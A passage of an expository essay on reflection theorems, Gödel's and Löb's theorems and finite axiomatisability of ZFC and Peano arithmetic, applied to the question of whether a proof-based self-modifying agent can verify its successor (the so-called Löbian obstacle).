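# Reflection theorems, finite axiomatisability and whether an agent can verify its successor

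## Theories, proofs and what verifying a successor means

Logicians study how much a system of axioms can prove about itself, and two systems are central to that study. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is the usual foundation for mathematics. Each system can prove, for any given finite set of its own axioms, that the set is free of contradiction, but it cannot prove this of all its axioms together unless the system is contradictory.

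Some AI safety researchers have applied results of this kind to a different problem. Suppose a program can rewrite itself, or build another program and hand over its work, but does so only when it has a proof that the outcome will be acceptable. The problem is how much it can prove about the new program, its successor, which will also reason from axioms. The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced an early treatment by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which they refined at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in November 2012 and April 2013. They found that the most direct formulation of the problem runs into the limits that Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb had discovered decades earlier.

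### Axioms, schemas and proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical rule must list them. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can decide whether a given list of formulas is a proof. Deciding whether a sentence has a proof is much harder. A program can go through all possible proofs in order and will find one if it exists, but otherwise the search never stops.

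PA starts from seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. These are weak. They prove 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but not the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x. For that one needs induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The symbol φ is a placeholder, and PA has one such axiom for every formula that one can put in its place. Putting in "0 + x = x" yields the missing general statement. Logicians call a rule of this sort, which produces one axiom per formula, an axiom schema. PA needs a schema because its variables range over numbers only, so it has no way to write "for every property" inside a single axiom. (This does not yet rule out some cleverer finite list of axioms with the same consequences.)

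ZFC also has schemas, and the important one is replacement. If a formula φ(x, y) assigns exactly one object y to each member x of a set, replacement guarantees that those objects y form a set. For example, we can start with the set of natural numbers, take the set of all its subsets, then the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Replacement guarantees that the results of all these steps form a set. Again, there is one axiom for every formula φ.

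A proof has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many axioms, even if the theory has infinitely many. A finite fragment of a theory is the theory given by finitely many of its axioms. If PA proved a contradiction, then one of its finite fragments would prove it too. A theory is finitely axiomatisable if some finite list of axioms in the same language proves exactly the same theorems.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is useless. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

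### Coding proofs as numbers

PA is about numbers, and its axioms do not mention proofs. Gödel's way round this was to code proofs as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one version of the method. First give each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke that means "plus one", 5 for "=", and so on. The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Next turn the sequence into a single number by using its entries as exponents of the prime numbers in order:

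2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so a sequence of symbols can always be recovered from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 stand for "0" followed by the stroke, which is the theory's name for the number one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives every proof its own number.

Checking a proof now becomes a calculation with numbers. For any theory T there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in T of the formula coded by y. "T proves φ" becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, the code of φ)". The consistency of T is expressed by the sentence Con(T), "no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1". Con(T) is in the language of PA, so we can ask whether PA proves it.

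Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a theory T is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can list and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove its own consistency statement, Con(T). The theorem applies to PA, ZFC and every stronger theory that meets these conditions.

The theorem concerns proof in T, and other theories may well prove Con(T). Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own. A proof of Con(T) in T would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. If T is consistent, it still comes close to proving Con(T). For each particular number n, it proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 by carrying out the check, but it cannot prove the single sentence covering all n.

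Whether a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on how Con(T) is worded. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised another formula for provability, which counts a proof of a sentence only if no smaller number codes a proof of the sentence's negation. For a consistent theory, this formula picks out the same theorems as the usual one, but the theory proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's wording, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. The usual reply is that Rosser's version no longer expresses what one wanted to know.

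Gödel's theorem also gives the standard example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives another consistent theory. That theory is unsound because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no such number exists.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback action, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes another action and supplies a formal proof, in a theory such as ZFC, that the expected utility of this action is at least that of the fallback. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their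 probabilities.) The agent takes the proposed action if it checks the proof and finds it valid, and otherwise takes the fallback. An action includes the state the agent leaves itself in afterwards, so replacing its own code also needs a proof. The design closely resembles Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that outsiders can trust such an agent because anyone who believes the theorems of the theory can see that the agent does at least as well as its fallback. This argument relies on the theory's soundness, and consistency alone would not be enough. They concede that an agent reasoning about the physical world by formal logic is unrealistic, but reply that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and that similar difficulties probably arise in other frameworks. The second point is a conjecture, supported by one example, a system based on probabilities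 in which a closely related paradox reappears. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) likewise treats the proof-demanding agent as the historical starting point, before moving on to agents that maximise expected utility.

A smaller example, which Weaver adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), shows the difficulty better. A machine that reasons in a theory T may press a button once it has proved a certain arithmetical sentence A. To save time, it builds a helper that searches for proofs in the same theory T and sends a signal when it finds a proof of A.

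When the signal arrives, the machine can establish that T proves A. But its rule requires A, and to get A from "T proves A" it would need the statement "if T proves A, then A". That statement is one instance of the soundness of T, and the machine has no proof of it. So it has to fetch the helper's proof and check it line by line, even though, as Weaver remarks, it already knows what the result will be.

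The rule could be changed so that a proof of "T proves A" also permits the machine to press. Weaver grants that this solves the present case, but it fails in others. The machine might prove "either A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either half, and then neither rule lets it press.

### Four things "verify" can mean

Suppose the machine's designers tell it to verify the helper before relying on it. Call the helper's theory T′, which may be the same as T. The designers might mean at least four things by "verify", and what Gödel's theorem implies for the machine depends mostly on which one they mean.

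They might want a proof of Con(T′), so that the helper never proves a contradiction. For some sentences A, this is all the machine needs. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) recalls that consistency is equivalent to soundness for sentences of universal form, roughly those stating that every number passes some mechanical check. Take "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". If this were false, a finite calculation would show that some even number is a counterexample, and T′ would prove the result. If T′ also proved the general sentence, it would be inconsistent. So a machine with a proof of Con(T′) can safely move from "T′ proves A" to A for such a sentence A. The argument fails for sentences asserting that a number of some kind exists, because no finite calculation refutes a false one. For example, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, but a helper reasoning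 in it would send its signal for the false sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

The same distinction applies to goals. "The successor never does X" has universal form if one can check at each moment whether the successor has done X, but "the successor will eventually press the button" does not have that form.

A more demanding requirement is the soundness schema of T′, which consists of the statements "if T′ proves φ, then φ", one for each φ. It has to be a schema because no formula in the language of T defines truth for that language, a result usually credited to Alfred Tarski, so "everything T′ proves is true" cannot be written as one sentence. A machine that had the schema could give the helper blanket trust, accepting in advance whatever the helper will prove without looking at the proofs. The button requires only the instance for A. A successor that chooses among many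 actions requires more than one instance, since the machine cannot tell beforehand which sentence the successor will prove. Fallenstein and Soares therefore use a version with a variable: for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n), where n can stand for whatever the successor observes and does.

When φ is 0 = 1, the schema's instance is equivalent to Con(T′), so if T′ is T and T is consistent, T cannot prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem extends this to every φ, showing that T proves an instance only if it also proves φ. The machine built the helper to find out whether T proves A, but it can prove "if the helper's theory proves A, then A" only if T does prove A.

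The designers might instead ask for a proof that the helper accepts only what the machine could itself prove, meaning that for every φ, if T′ proves φ, then T proves φ. This is often easy to prove. It is trivial if both use the same theory, and nearly trivial if the axioms of T′ are a finite selection from those of T. A human designer who already believes the theorems of T may want nothing further, because such a helper adds no new way of being wrong. The machine gains much less, because when the signal comes it can conclude only that T proves A, and it still cannot infer A from that.

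Finally, "verify" can mean checking each proof as it arrives. This requires no proof about the helper, which can be unreliable or reason by methods nobody understands, as long as it hands over a valid proof in T. Once the machine has checked that proof, it has its own proof of A and may press the button. The proof must be short enough for the machine to check, and Weaver points out that a formal proof of A can be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that it exists. The machine must also press the button itself. If the helper may press it alone, the machine has to approve in advance every judgement the helper will make, which Weaver considers the much harder problem.

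### Two uses of the word "reflection"

The word "reflection" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In proof theory, the branch of logic that studies formal proofs, a reflection principle for T is the soundness schema or some restricted form of it. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes reflection over T as the principle that whatever T proves is true. In set theory, the "Reflection Principle" is a theorem about the universe of all sets. The textbook chapter *Models of Set Theory* states that for any finite number of formulas there is a set in which those formulas have the same truth values as in the whole universe.

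Confusing the set-theoretic reflection theorem with the soundness schema can lead to serious errors, because ZFC proves every instance of the theorem but, if it is consistent, cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema. Below, "reflection theorem" always means the result about sets, and "soundness schema" means the statements "if T proves φ, then φ".

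## The reflection theorems and why ZFC has no finite axiomatisation

Set theorists arrange the universe of sets in levels, and the set in the reflection theorem can always be one of them. For any given finite list of its axioms, ZFC proves that some level satisfies them all, and hence that the list is consistent. If a finite list axiomatised the whole theory, ZFC would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

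### The levels V_α

Ordinals number the levels. They continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and the sequence never ends. Ordinals like ω and ω + ω, which are not 0 and have no immediate predecessor, are limit ordinals. The levels are:

- V₀ is the empty set, ∅.
- The level after V_α is the set of all subsets of V_α.
- If λ is a limit ordinal, V_λ contains everything in the earlier levels.

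The first six levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. V_ω contains every set one can build from ∅ in finitely many steps. Infinite sets, such as the set of natural numbers, first appear in level ω + 1. Each level includes the earlier ones, and ZFC proves that every set belongs to some level. The rank of a set x is the least α such that x ⊆ V_α, and the members of x always have lower rank than x.

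A formula holds in V_β if it is true when "for all x" and "there is an x" range only over the members of V_β. V_β reflects a formula if, whichever members of V_β its free variables stand for, the formula holds in V_β exactly when it is true in the universe. At the start of the 1960s, Azriel Lévy and Richard Montague published the theorem that, for any finite list of formulas, ZFC proves that for every ordinal α there is a larger ordinal β such that V_β reflects every formula on the list.

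### The proof

The lecture notes *Models of Set Theory* (not the textbook chapter of the same name) give the proof in full. We first add to the list every subformula of its formulas, which keeps the list finite. We can also write "for all x" as "there is no x such that not", so that "there is" is the only quantifier.

A level V_β and the universe agree about x ∈ y and x = y, which contain no quantifiers. If they agree about two formulas, they also agree about the negation of each and about their conjunction. Disagreement can arise only from a formula "there is an x such that ψ(x, y)", when the universe contains a suitable x, called a witness, but V_β does not. So it is enough to find a level β such that whenever y is in V_β and a witness exists, V_β contains a witness.

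The construction starts at level γ₀ = α + 1. For each formula "there is an x such that ψ(x, y)" on the list, and each y in level γ₀ for which a witness exists, we assign to y the least ordinal whose level contains a witness. These y form a set, so by the axiom of replacement the assigned ordinals also form a set, and so have an upper bound. Since the list is finite, one ordinal γ₁ above γ₀ is high enough for all the formulas. Level γ₁ then contains a witness for each formula and each y in level γ₀ for which one exists.

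Level γ₁ also contains new sets y, which may need witnesses from higher levels. So we repeat the step to get γ₂, γ₃ and so on, once for each natural number, and let β be the limit. Any y in V_β belongs to some level γₚ, so its witnesses appear by level γₚ₊₁, which is part of V_β. (If a formula has several free variables, their values all lie in one level γₚ, because there are finitely many of them.) This completes the proof.

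The list has to be finite because the proof uses replacement, which applies only to an assignment defined by a single formula. Here that formula, "the least γ such that some x in V_γ satisfies ψ(x, y)", has to contain ψ. Finitely many of these definitions can be combined into one, but infinitely many would require a formula that defines truth for arbitrary ψ, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The textbook chapter *Models of Set Theory* gives the short argument. Suppose there were such a formula, and number all formulas with one free variable φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The formula "φₓ is not true of x" would be on this list, say as φₖ. Substituting k for x would then give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

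### One formula worked through

Take the formula

∃y ∀z (z ⊆ x → z ∈ y)

It says that some set y contains every subset of x. By the power set axiom this is true of every set x.

V₃ does not reflect the formula, which is true of x = {∅, {∅}} in the universe but false of x in V₃. The subsets of x are the four members of V₃, namely ∅, {∅}, {{∅}} and x itself, so a suitable y would have to contain all four. But every member of V₃ is a subset of V₂, and x is not a member of V₂, so no member of V₃ contains x.

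Suppose the procedure starts from V₃. A set that contains all subsets of x contains x itself, so its rank is at least one higher than the rank of x, and the power set of x has exactly that rank. The witnesses for x in V₃ are therefore in V₄, those for x in V₄ are in V₅, and so on. The other quantifiers add no further levels. A counterexample to "every subset z of x is in y" is a subset of x, so it is already in any level that contains x, and the quantifier in "⊆" ranges only over members of z. Each round therefore adds one level, and the limit is V_ω, which reflects the formula. Starting from V_ω, the same procedure leads to level ω + ω.

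Most of ZFC is equally easy to reflect. The lecture notes show that every limit level beyond ω satisfies all the axioms of ZFC except possibly replacement. Replacement fails at level ω + ω. This level contains every set in the sequence that starts with the natural numbers and in which each later set is the set of all subsets of the one before. Replacement guarantees a set containing the whole sequence, but that set has rank ω + ω and so is not in the level. If this instance of replacement is on the list, β has to be larger than ω + ω.

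So the restriction to finite lists matters only for replacement. Chen (2024), in *Reflection Theorem*, states that for any finite list of axioms of ZFC, ZFC proves that some V_α satisfies the list together with all the axioms other than replacement.

### Why no finite list is enough

If some V_β satisfies a list of axioms, the list is consistent, because the rules of proof preserve truth in V_β and a contradiction is never true there. ZFC can carry out this argument because V_β is a set, and ZFC can define truth in a set-sized structure, though not in the whole universe. For each finite fragment F of ZFC, ZFC proves by reflection that some V_β satisfies F, and therefore proves Con(F).

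Suppose some finite list of axioms had the same theorems as ZFC, and let σ be the conjunction of those axioms. ZFC proves σ, so by the reflection theorem it proves that some V_β satisfies σ, and hence it proves Con(σ). But σ proves everything that ZFC proves, so σ proves Con(σ). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, σ is inconsistent, and so is ZFC. So if ZFC is consistent, it is not finitely axiomatisable.

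A different argument reaches the same conclusion without Gödel's theorem or coding proofs as numbers. Suppose again that σ axiomatises ZFC. Some level satisfies σ, and every nonempty collection of ordinals has a least member, so let α be the least ordinal such that V_α satisfies σ. Since σ holds in V_α, everything σ proves also holds there. σ proves "some level satisfies σ", so V_α contains an ordinal β for which "V_β satisfies σ" holds in V_α.

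This is true in the universe as well as in V_α. V_α contains all the subsets of each of its members, so the set that meets the definition of V_β inside V_α is the real V_β. Whether V_β satisfies σ depends only on the members of V_β, which are the same in V_α and in the universe. So V_β really satisfies σ, and β is smaller than α, which contradicts the choice of α as the least such ordinal. This contradiction follows from σ alone, so σ is inconsistent.

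Both arguments require only that σ proves the reflection theorem for σ itself, not that σ is equivalent to ZFC. This condition holds whenever σ proves all of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The arguments therefore give a stronger result, stated by both the textbook chapter and Chen, that no consistent extension of ZF in the same language is finitely axiomatisable. Mathematicians sometimes add powerful new axioms to ZFC, such as axioms asserting that extremely large sets exist, but no finite number of such axioms makes the replacement schema redundant.

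### The counterpart for Peano arithmetic

PA has no levels V_α, but it also proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, as Mostowski (1952) showed in *Models of axiomatic systems*. Detlefsen (2001) says in *reflexivity of PA*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, that Mostowski and Montague (in 1957) both used this result to conclude that PA is not finitely axiomatisable.

The proof replaces levels of the universe with levels of sentence complexity. Tarski's theorem again implies that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each fixed level of complexity, some formula defines truth for the sentences up to that level. We call these partial truth definitions Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on.

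Tr₀ covers sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "every x below 100 has a certain property". A finite calculation settles each such sentence, and PA can describe the calculation. Tr₁ covers sentences with one block of unbounded quantifiers in front. For example, "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true if Tr₀ applies to φ(k) for some number k. Tr₂ is built on Tr₁ in the same way, and so on. Each definition contains more quantifiers than the one before, so no single formula combines them all.

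Any finite set of PA's axioms has some maximum complexity n, and PA proves that each axiom in the set is true in the sense of Trₙ. A proof from these axioms can pass through formulas much more complex than its axioms and its conclusion, and Trₙ does not cover those, so we cannot go through the proof as it stands and show that every line is true. A method due to Gentzen rewrites any proof so that only parts of the axioms and of the conclusion occur in it, and PA can show that the method always works. PA then proves, by induction on the length of the rewritten proof, that every line is true in the sense of Trₙ. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1.

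That last induction uses an axiom of PA in which the formula φ contains Trₙ. If the fragment is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem, so the proof must use some axioms outside the fragment. PA always has such axioms because its schema includes induction for more complex formulas, just as ZFC always has further instances of replacement.

From here the argument uses Gödel exactly as it does for ZFC. Ryll-Nardzewski (1952), in *The role of the axiom of induction in elementary arithmetic*, published in the same journal volume, gave a proof that Detlefsen describes as more direct. Such a proof can use nonstandard models, which are structures that satisfy PA but contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

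We choose an extra number a in such a model and keep only the numbers that some formula of complexity at most n defines from a. If n is large enough, the given finite list of axioms still holds in this reduced structure, but full induction fails. To see this, we call a number i sufficient if every remaining number has such a definition with a code smaller than i. Every extra number is sufficient, because the definitions are actual formulas and their codes are ordinary numbers. No ordinary number is sufficient, because only finitely many definitions have codes below it, and they cannot single out infinitely many numbers. So the sufficient numbers are exactly the extra ones, and there is no least extra number, since subtracting 1 from one of them gives another. But PA proves that if some number has a property, there is a least number with that property. Since this fails in the reduced structure,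 the finite list does not prove all of PA.

### "For each n" and "for all n"

List the axioms of ZFC in some mechanical order, and let Fₙ be the theory given by the first n of them. The reflection theorem shows that

for each n, ZFC proves Con(Fₙ).

There is one proof for F₁, another for F₂, and so on. It does not follow that

ZFC proves "for all n, Con(Fₙ)",

which would require a single proof covering every n at once. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists. Any proof of a contradiction uses finitely many axioms, and ZFC can prove this simple fact. So in ZFC the sentence "for all n, Con(Fₙ)" is equivalent to Con(ZFC), which ZFC does not prove.

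ZFC can prove Con(Fₙ) for each ordinary number n without proving "for all n, Con(Fₙ)" because its axioms do not determine what the numbers are. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC together with the negation of Con(ZFC), and this theory has a model. In the model there is a "number" n such that Fₙ is inconsistent. It cannot be 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary number, because ZFC proves Con(Fₙ) for each of those, so it must be an extra number like those in the nonstandard models of PA. A proof of "for all n, Con(Fₙ)" would have to rule out these extra numbers as counterexamples too.

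ZFC nevertheless comes very close to proving "for all n, Con(Fₙ)". The proof of the reflection theorem gives a program that, for any given n, writes out a ZFC proof of Con(Fₙ). ZFC can also prove that the program never fails, so it proves "for all n, ZFC proves Con(Fₙ)". (Some logicians argue that such a procedure, which they call a selector proof, should itself count as a proof of consistency.) Removing the words "ZFC proves" to get "for all n, Con(Fₙ)" requires the soundness schema. The machine with the button was in the same position when it had established that T proves A but could not conclude A.

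The compactness theorem seems to let ZFC prove its own consistency. The theorem states that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. ZFC proves this theorem, and it also proves, for each finite part of its own axioms, that the part has a model. So ZFC ought to prove that all its axioms together have a model, which implies Con(ZFC).

The mistake is again in the order of the quantifiers. To apply the compactness theorem inside ZFC, we would need ZFC to prove the single sentence "every finite part of ZFC has a model". ZFC proves each instance of this sentence but not the sentence itself, so we cannot apply the theorem there.

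We can still apply compactness from outside, as the lecture notes *Models of Set Theory* do. We add to the language of ZFC a name M, along with infinitely many axioms. One states that M is a countable set that contains all the members of its members, and the others state, for each axiom of ZFC, that it holds in M. If ZFC is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, because a proof in it uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and ZFC proves that some set satisfies those. For the same reason, ZFC already proves every theorem of the enlarged theory that does not mention M. The enlarged theory proves of each axiom of ZFC that it holds in M, but it does not prove "all axioms of ZFC hold in M", because Con(ZFC) would follow.

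Proving that a single level satisfies all of ZFC requires a new assumption. If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the operations of ZFC cannot reach from smaller sizes, then V_κ satisfies every axiom. ZFC plus the axiom "there is an inaccessible cardinal" therefore proves Con(ZFC), though it does not prove its own consistency.

### Proving the theorem one instance at a time

ZF can prove the reflection theorem for each formula separately, but it cannot state the theorem for all formulas at once. Writing "for every formula φ, some level reflects φ" in the language of sets would require defining truth in the universe. In *The Reflection Theorem*, Paulson wanted to check the theorem by computer with Isabelle/ZF, but this version of the proof assistant Isabelle works in ZF and so could not express the theorem as a single statement.

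Paulson wanted a proof that does as little as possible outside ZF, and chose one due to Mostowski. It goes through the ways of building up a formula, and each case is an ordinary theorem of ZF. To make the cases fit together, it proves that each formula has a collection of ordinals whose levels reflect it and that this collection is both unbounded and closed under limits, meaning that the limit of any set of ordinals in the collection is also in it. The intersection of two such collections is also unbounded and closed, so if one collection works for φ and another for ψ, their intersection works for "φ and ψ".

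The development has about 90 lemmas and theorems. Isabelle checked every case, but the step from the cases to "all formulas" remained outside the system. Paulson instead used Isabelle's general-purpose automatic prover, which takes a specific formula and combines the cases into a proof for it. One test example is the formula about subsets worked through above. The prover took 90 milliseconds on a longer version with "⊆" written out.

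Paulson proved a theorem about intersections of infinitely many collections, but it applies only to a family that a single formula describes. No formula expresses, for variable n, "level β reflects the nth axiom of ZFC", so the theorem can't be used to intersect the collections for all the axioms of ZFC and find a level that satisfies every axiom at once.

Paulson notes the irony that either a stronger or a weaker theory than ZF could have stated the reflection theorem in full. Grzegorz Bancerek had earlier proved it in the proof assistant Mizar, whose set theory is stronger than ZF and can define truth for the universe that ZF describes. A much weaker theory that covers only formulas and proofs can state it as "for every formula φ, ZF proves that some level reflects φ".

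### Theories that do have finitely many axioms

Two well-known theories show that having infinitely many axioms is not why ZFC and PA fail to prove their own consistency.

Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (NBG) has variables for classes as well as for sets. A class is a collection that may be too large to be a set, such as the collection of all sets. With class variables, replacement becomes a single axiom, which says that if a class is a function, its values on any set form a set. NBG also needs axioms ensuring that every formula that quantifies only over sets defines a class. Finitely many axioms are enough for this, although it seems to require a schema. Such formulas are built from "x ∈ y" and "x = y" by a few operations, each of which corresponds to an operation on classes, and the axioms state that classes are closed under these operations. For example, negation corresponds to complement,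 and "and" corresponds to intersection.

NBG proves the same theorems about sets as ZFC. This is compatible with the result that no consistent extension of ZF is finitely axiomatisable, because that result covers theories in the language of ZF, and NBG has a larger language. The argument with the least α also fails for NBG, because NBG proves the reflection theorem for formulas that quantify only over sets, but its axioms quantify over classes.

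ACA₀ (from "arithmetical comprehension axiom") is to PA what NBG is to ZFC. It has variables for sets of numbers, so a single axiom can state induction for all such sets. Further axioms, which again reduce to a finite list, guarantee that each formula that quantifies only over numbers defines a set. ACA₀ proves the same theorems about numbers as PA.

Gödel's second theorem applies to NBG and ACA₀ as it does to ZFC and PA, so if they are consistent they do not prove their own consistency. Having finitely many axioms is even a disadvantage in one respect. The full list of NBG's axioms is a finite part of NBG, so there is a finite part of NBG whose consistency NBG does not prove. ZFC proves the consistency of every finite part of ZFC. (NBG can do this too, for the finite parts of ZFC, because it proves everything about sets that ZFC proves.)

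An agent that reasons in ZFC can also prove every instance of the soundness schema "if F proves A, then A" for any finite fragment F of ZFC. Given a sentence A, ZFC with "not A" added is an extension of ZFC in the same language, so the reflection theorem applies to it too, and it proves that F with "not A" is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if A is false, then F with "not A" is consistent, and so F does not prove A. The contrapositive is "if F proves A, then A". The same argument works for PA and its finite fragments. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns proofs in ZFC itself and not proofs in F.

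If the machine with the button has ZFC as its own theory and restricts its helper to the axioms in F, it can therefore prove, before the helper starts, that A is true if the helper finds a proof of A. When the helper signals that it has found one, the machine may press the button without checking the proof. It can trust the helper's proofs of other sentences in the same way.

However, the helper may miss theorems whose proofs need axioms outside F. For most purposes this may be a small loss. Joe Shipman, whose mailing-list question Detlefsen was answering, described a finitely axiomatised theory that uses only finitely many instances of replacement, and estimated that it would suffice for more than 99% of ordinary mathematics. That figure is an informal guess, but few mathematical arguments outside set theory need replacement.

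The machine must also fix F in advance. It could approve any single finite fragment Fₙ, but letting the helper choose the fragment after seeing the problem requires a proof of "for all n, if Fₙ proves A, then A". In ZFC that is equivalent to "if ZFC proves A, then A", which by Löb's theorem the machine can prove only if it can already prove A. The helper faces the same limits when it builds a helper of its own, except that it has to start from F, which is weaker than ZFC.

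## The view that an agent can trust only weaker successors

A parent that reasons in ZFC can trust a successor restricted to a finite fragment of ZFC, but that successor has fewer axioms than its parent, and its own successors will have fewer still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued in 2013 that agents following the most obvious rules can give blanket trust only to successors whose theories are weaker than their own.

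### The argument

Suppose a parent reasons in a theory T, has a goal G, such as "the world is never destroyed", and is considering whether to build a successor that reasons in T′. For any action b, let "b → G" stand for "if the successor takes action b, then G".

1. The successor's design lets it take an action b only once it has a proof of b → G in T′.
2. The parent confirms this by reading the design. So it can prove in T that, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then T′ proves b → G.
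3. The parent also acts only on proof, so before it builds the successor it needs a proof in T that G will hold whatever action the successor takes.
4. To get such a proof from what it learned by reading the design, the parent needs "if T′ proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b. These are instances of the soundness schema of T′.

The parent would not need the soundness schema if it could predict the successor's action and prove for itself that this action achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with what they call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If the parent can work out the successor's exact action, the successor is hardly cleverer than the parent. So the parent should reason only about "every action b that the successor might take".

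A parent ought to trust an exact copy of itself, so T is the obvious choice for T′. With that choice, the parent needs T's own soundness schema, but Löb's theorem limits which instances of the schema T can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about any theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic:

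- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof of φ by calculation.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the fact about checking proofs, now proved within T.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to their own code numbers. The method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

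Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves every line of the following:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T proves line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distributing □ over the arrow in line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing □ once more.
5. □L → □□L, which is an instance of □φ → □□φ.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
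8. L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L, because T proves line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence φ. The proof does not use the assumption until line 7, and from there it derives φ whether or not φ is true.

For the parent, φ is b → G. If T proves "if T proves b → G, then b → G", then T already proves b → G. The parent needs the quoted statement for every action b open to the successor, so it must already be able to prove that each of these actions achieves the goal. The successor could then just as well act at random. If there is even one action whose outcome the parent cannot settle, the argument fails, even though the successor has the same axioms and standards of proof as the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

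A parent has the same problem with a successor that has more axioms. Every proof in T is also a proof in any theory T′ that includes the axioms of T, so a parent that could prove the soundness schema of T′ could also prove that of T.

### A tower of theories

People who believe everything that T proves also believe T's soundness schema, so they can add the schema to T as new axioms. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* says there is some philosophical appeal in the idea that accepting a theory makes it natural to accept its soundness too. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema of T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema of T+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in T+1 can give blanket trust to a successor that reasons in T.

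If the designers give the first agent T+1000, its successor can have T+999, the next T+998, and so on until the thousandth successor has T. That agent cannot approve a successor with the axioms of T, so it either has no successor or has one with a weaker theory.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider infinite stages. T+ω combines the theories T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. It proves the soundness schema of T+n for each particular n, but not its own, so a parent that uses T+ω must pick a particular n and build a successor that uses T+n. In general, T+α consists of T and the soundness schemas of all the earlier stages. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) defines such stages for any ordinal α that has a suitable notation, so that a program can still list the axioms.

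A parent with T+α can approve a successor with T+β whenever β is smaller than α. But a strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, because an infinite one would be a collection of ordinals with no least member. Suppose the designers start at ω + 2. The next agents can have ω + 1 and then ω, but the one after that must have some natural number, say 1,000,000, and the line reaches T at most a million steps later. Starting with a larger ordinal lets the agents delay choosing a number, and choose a bigger one, but the sequence still ends.

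Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to yield successors that reason better than their parents. T+1 proves Con(T), which T does not. If T is PA, then T+1 also proves some well-known facts about natural numbers that PA does not, such as that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero.

### An example in Peano arithmetic

We can see the same pattern within PA. A Σₙ formula has n alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, starting with "there is", followed by a part with only bounded quantifiers. A Πₙ formula is the same but starts with "for all". Sentences of universal form are Π₁. The theory IΣₙ has PA's basic axioms but allows induction only for Σₙ formulas, and PA is the union of these theories. For n ≥ 1, each IΣₙ is finitely axiomatisable.

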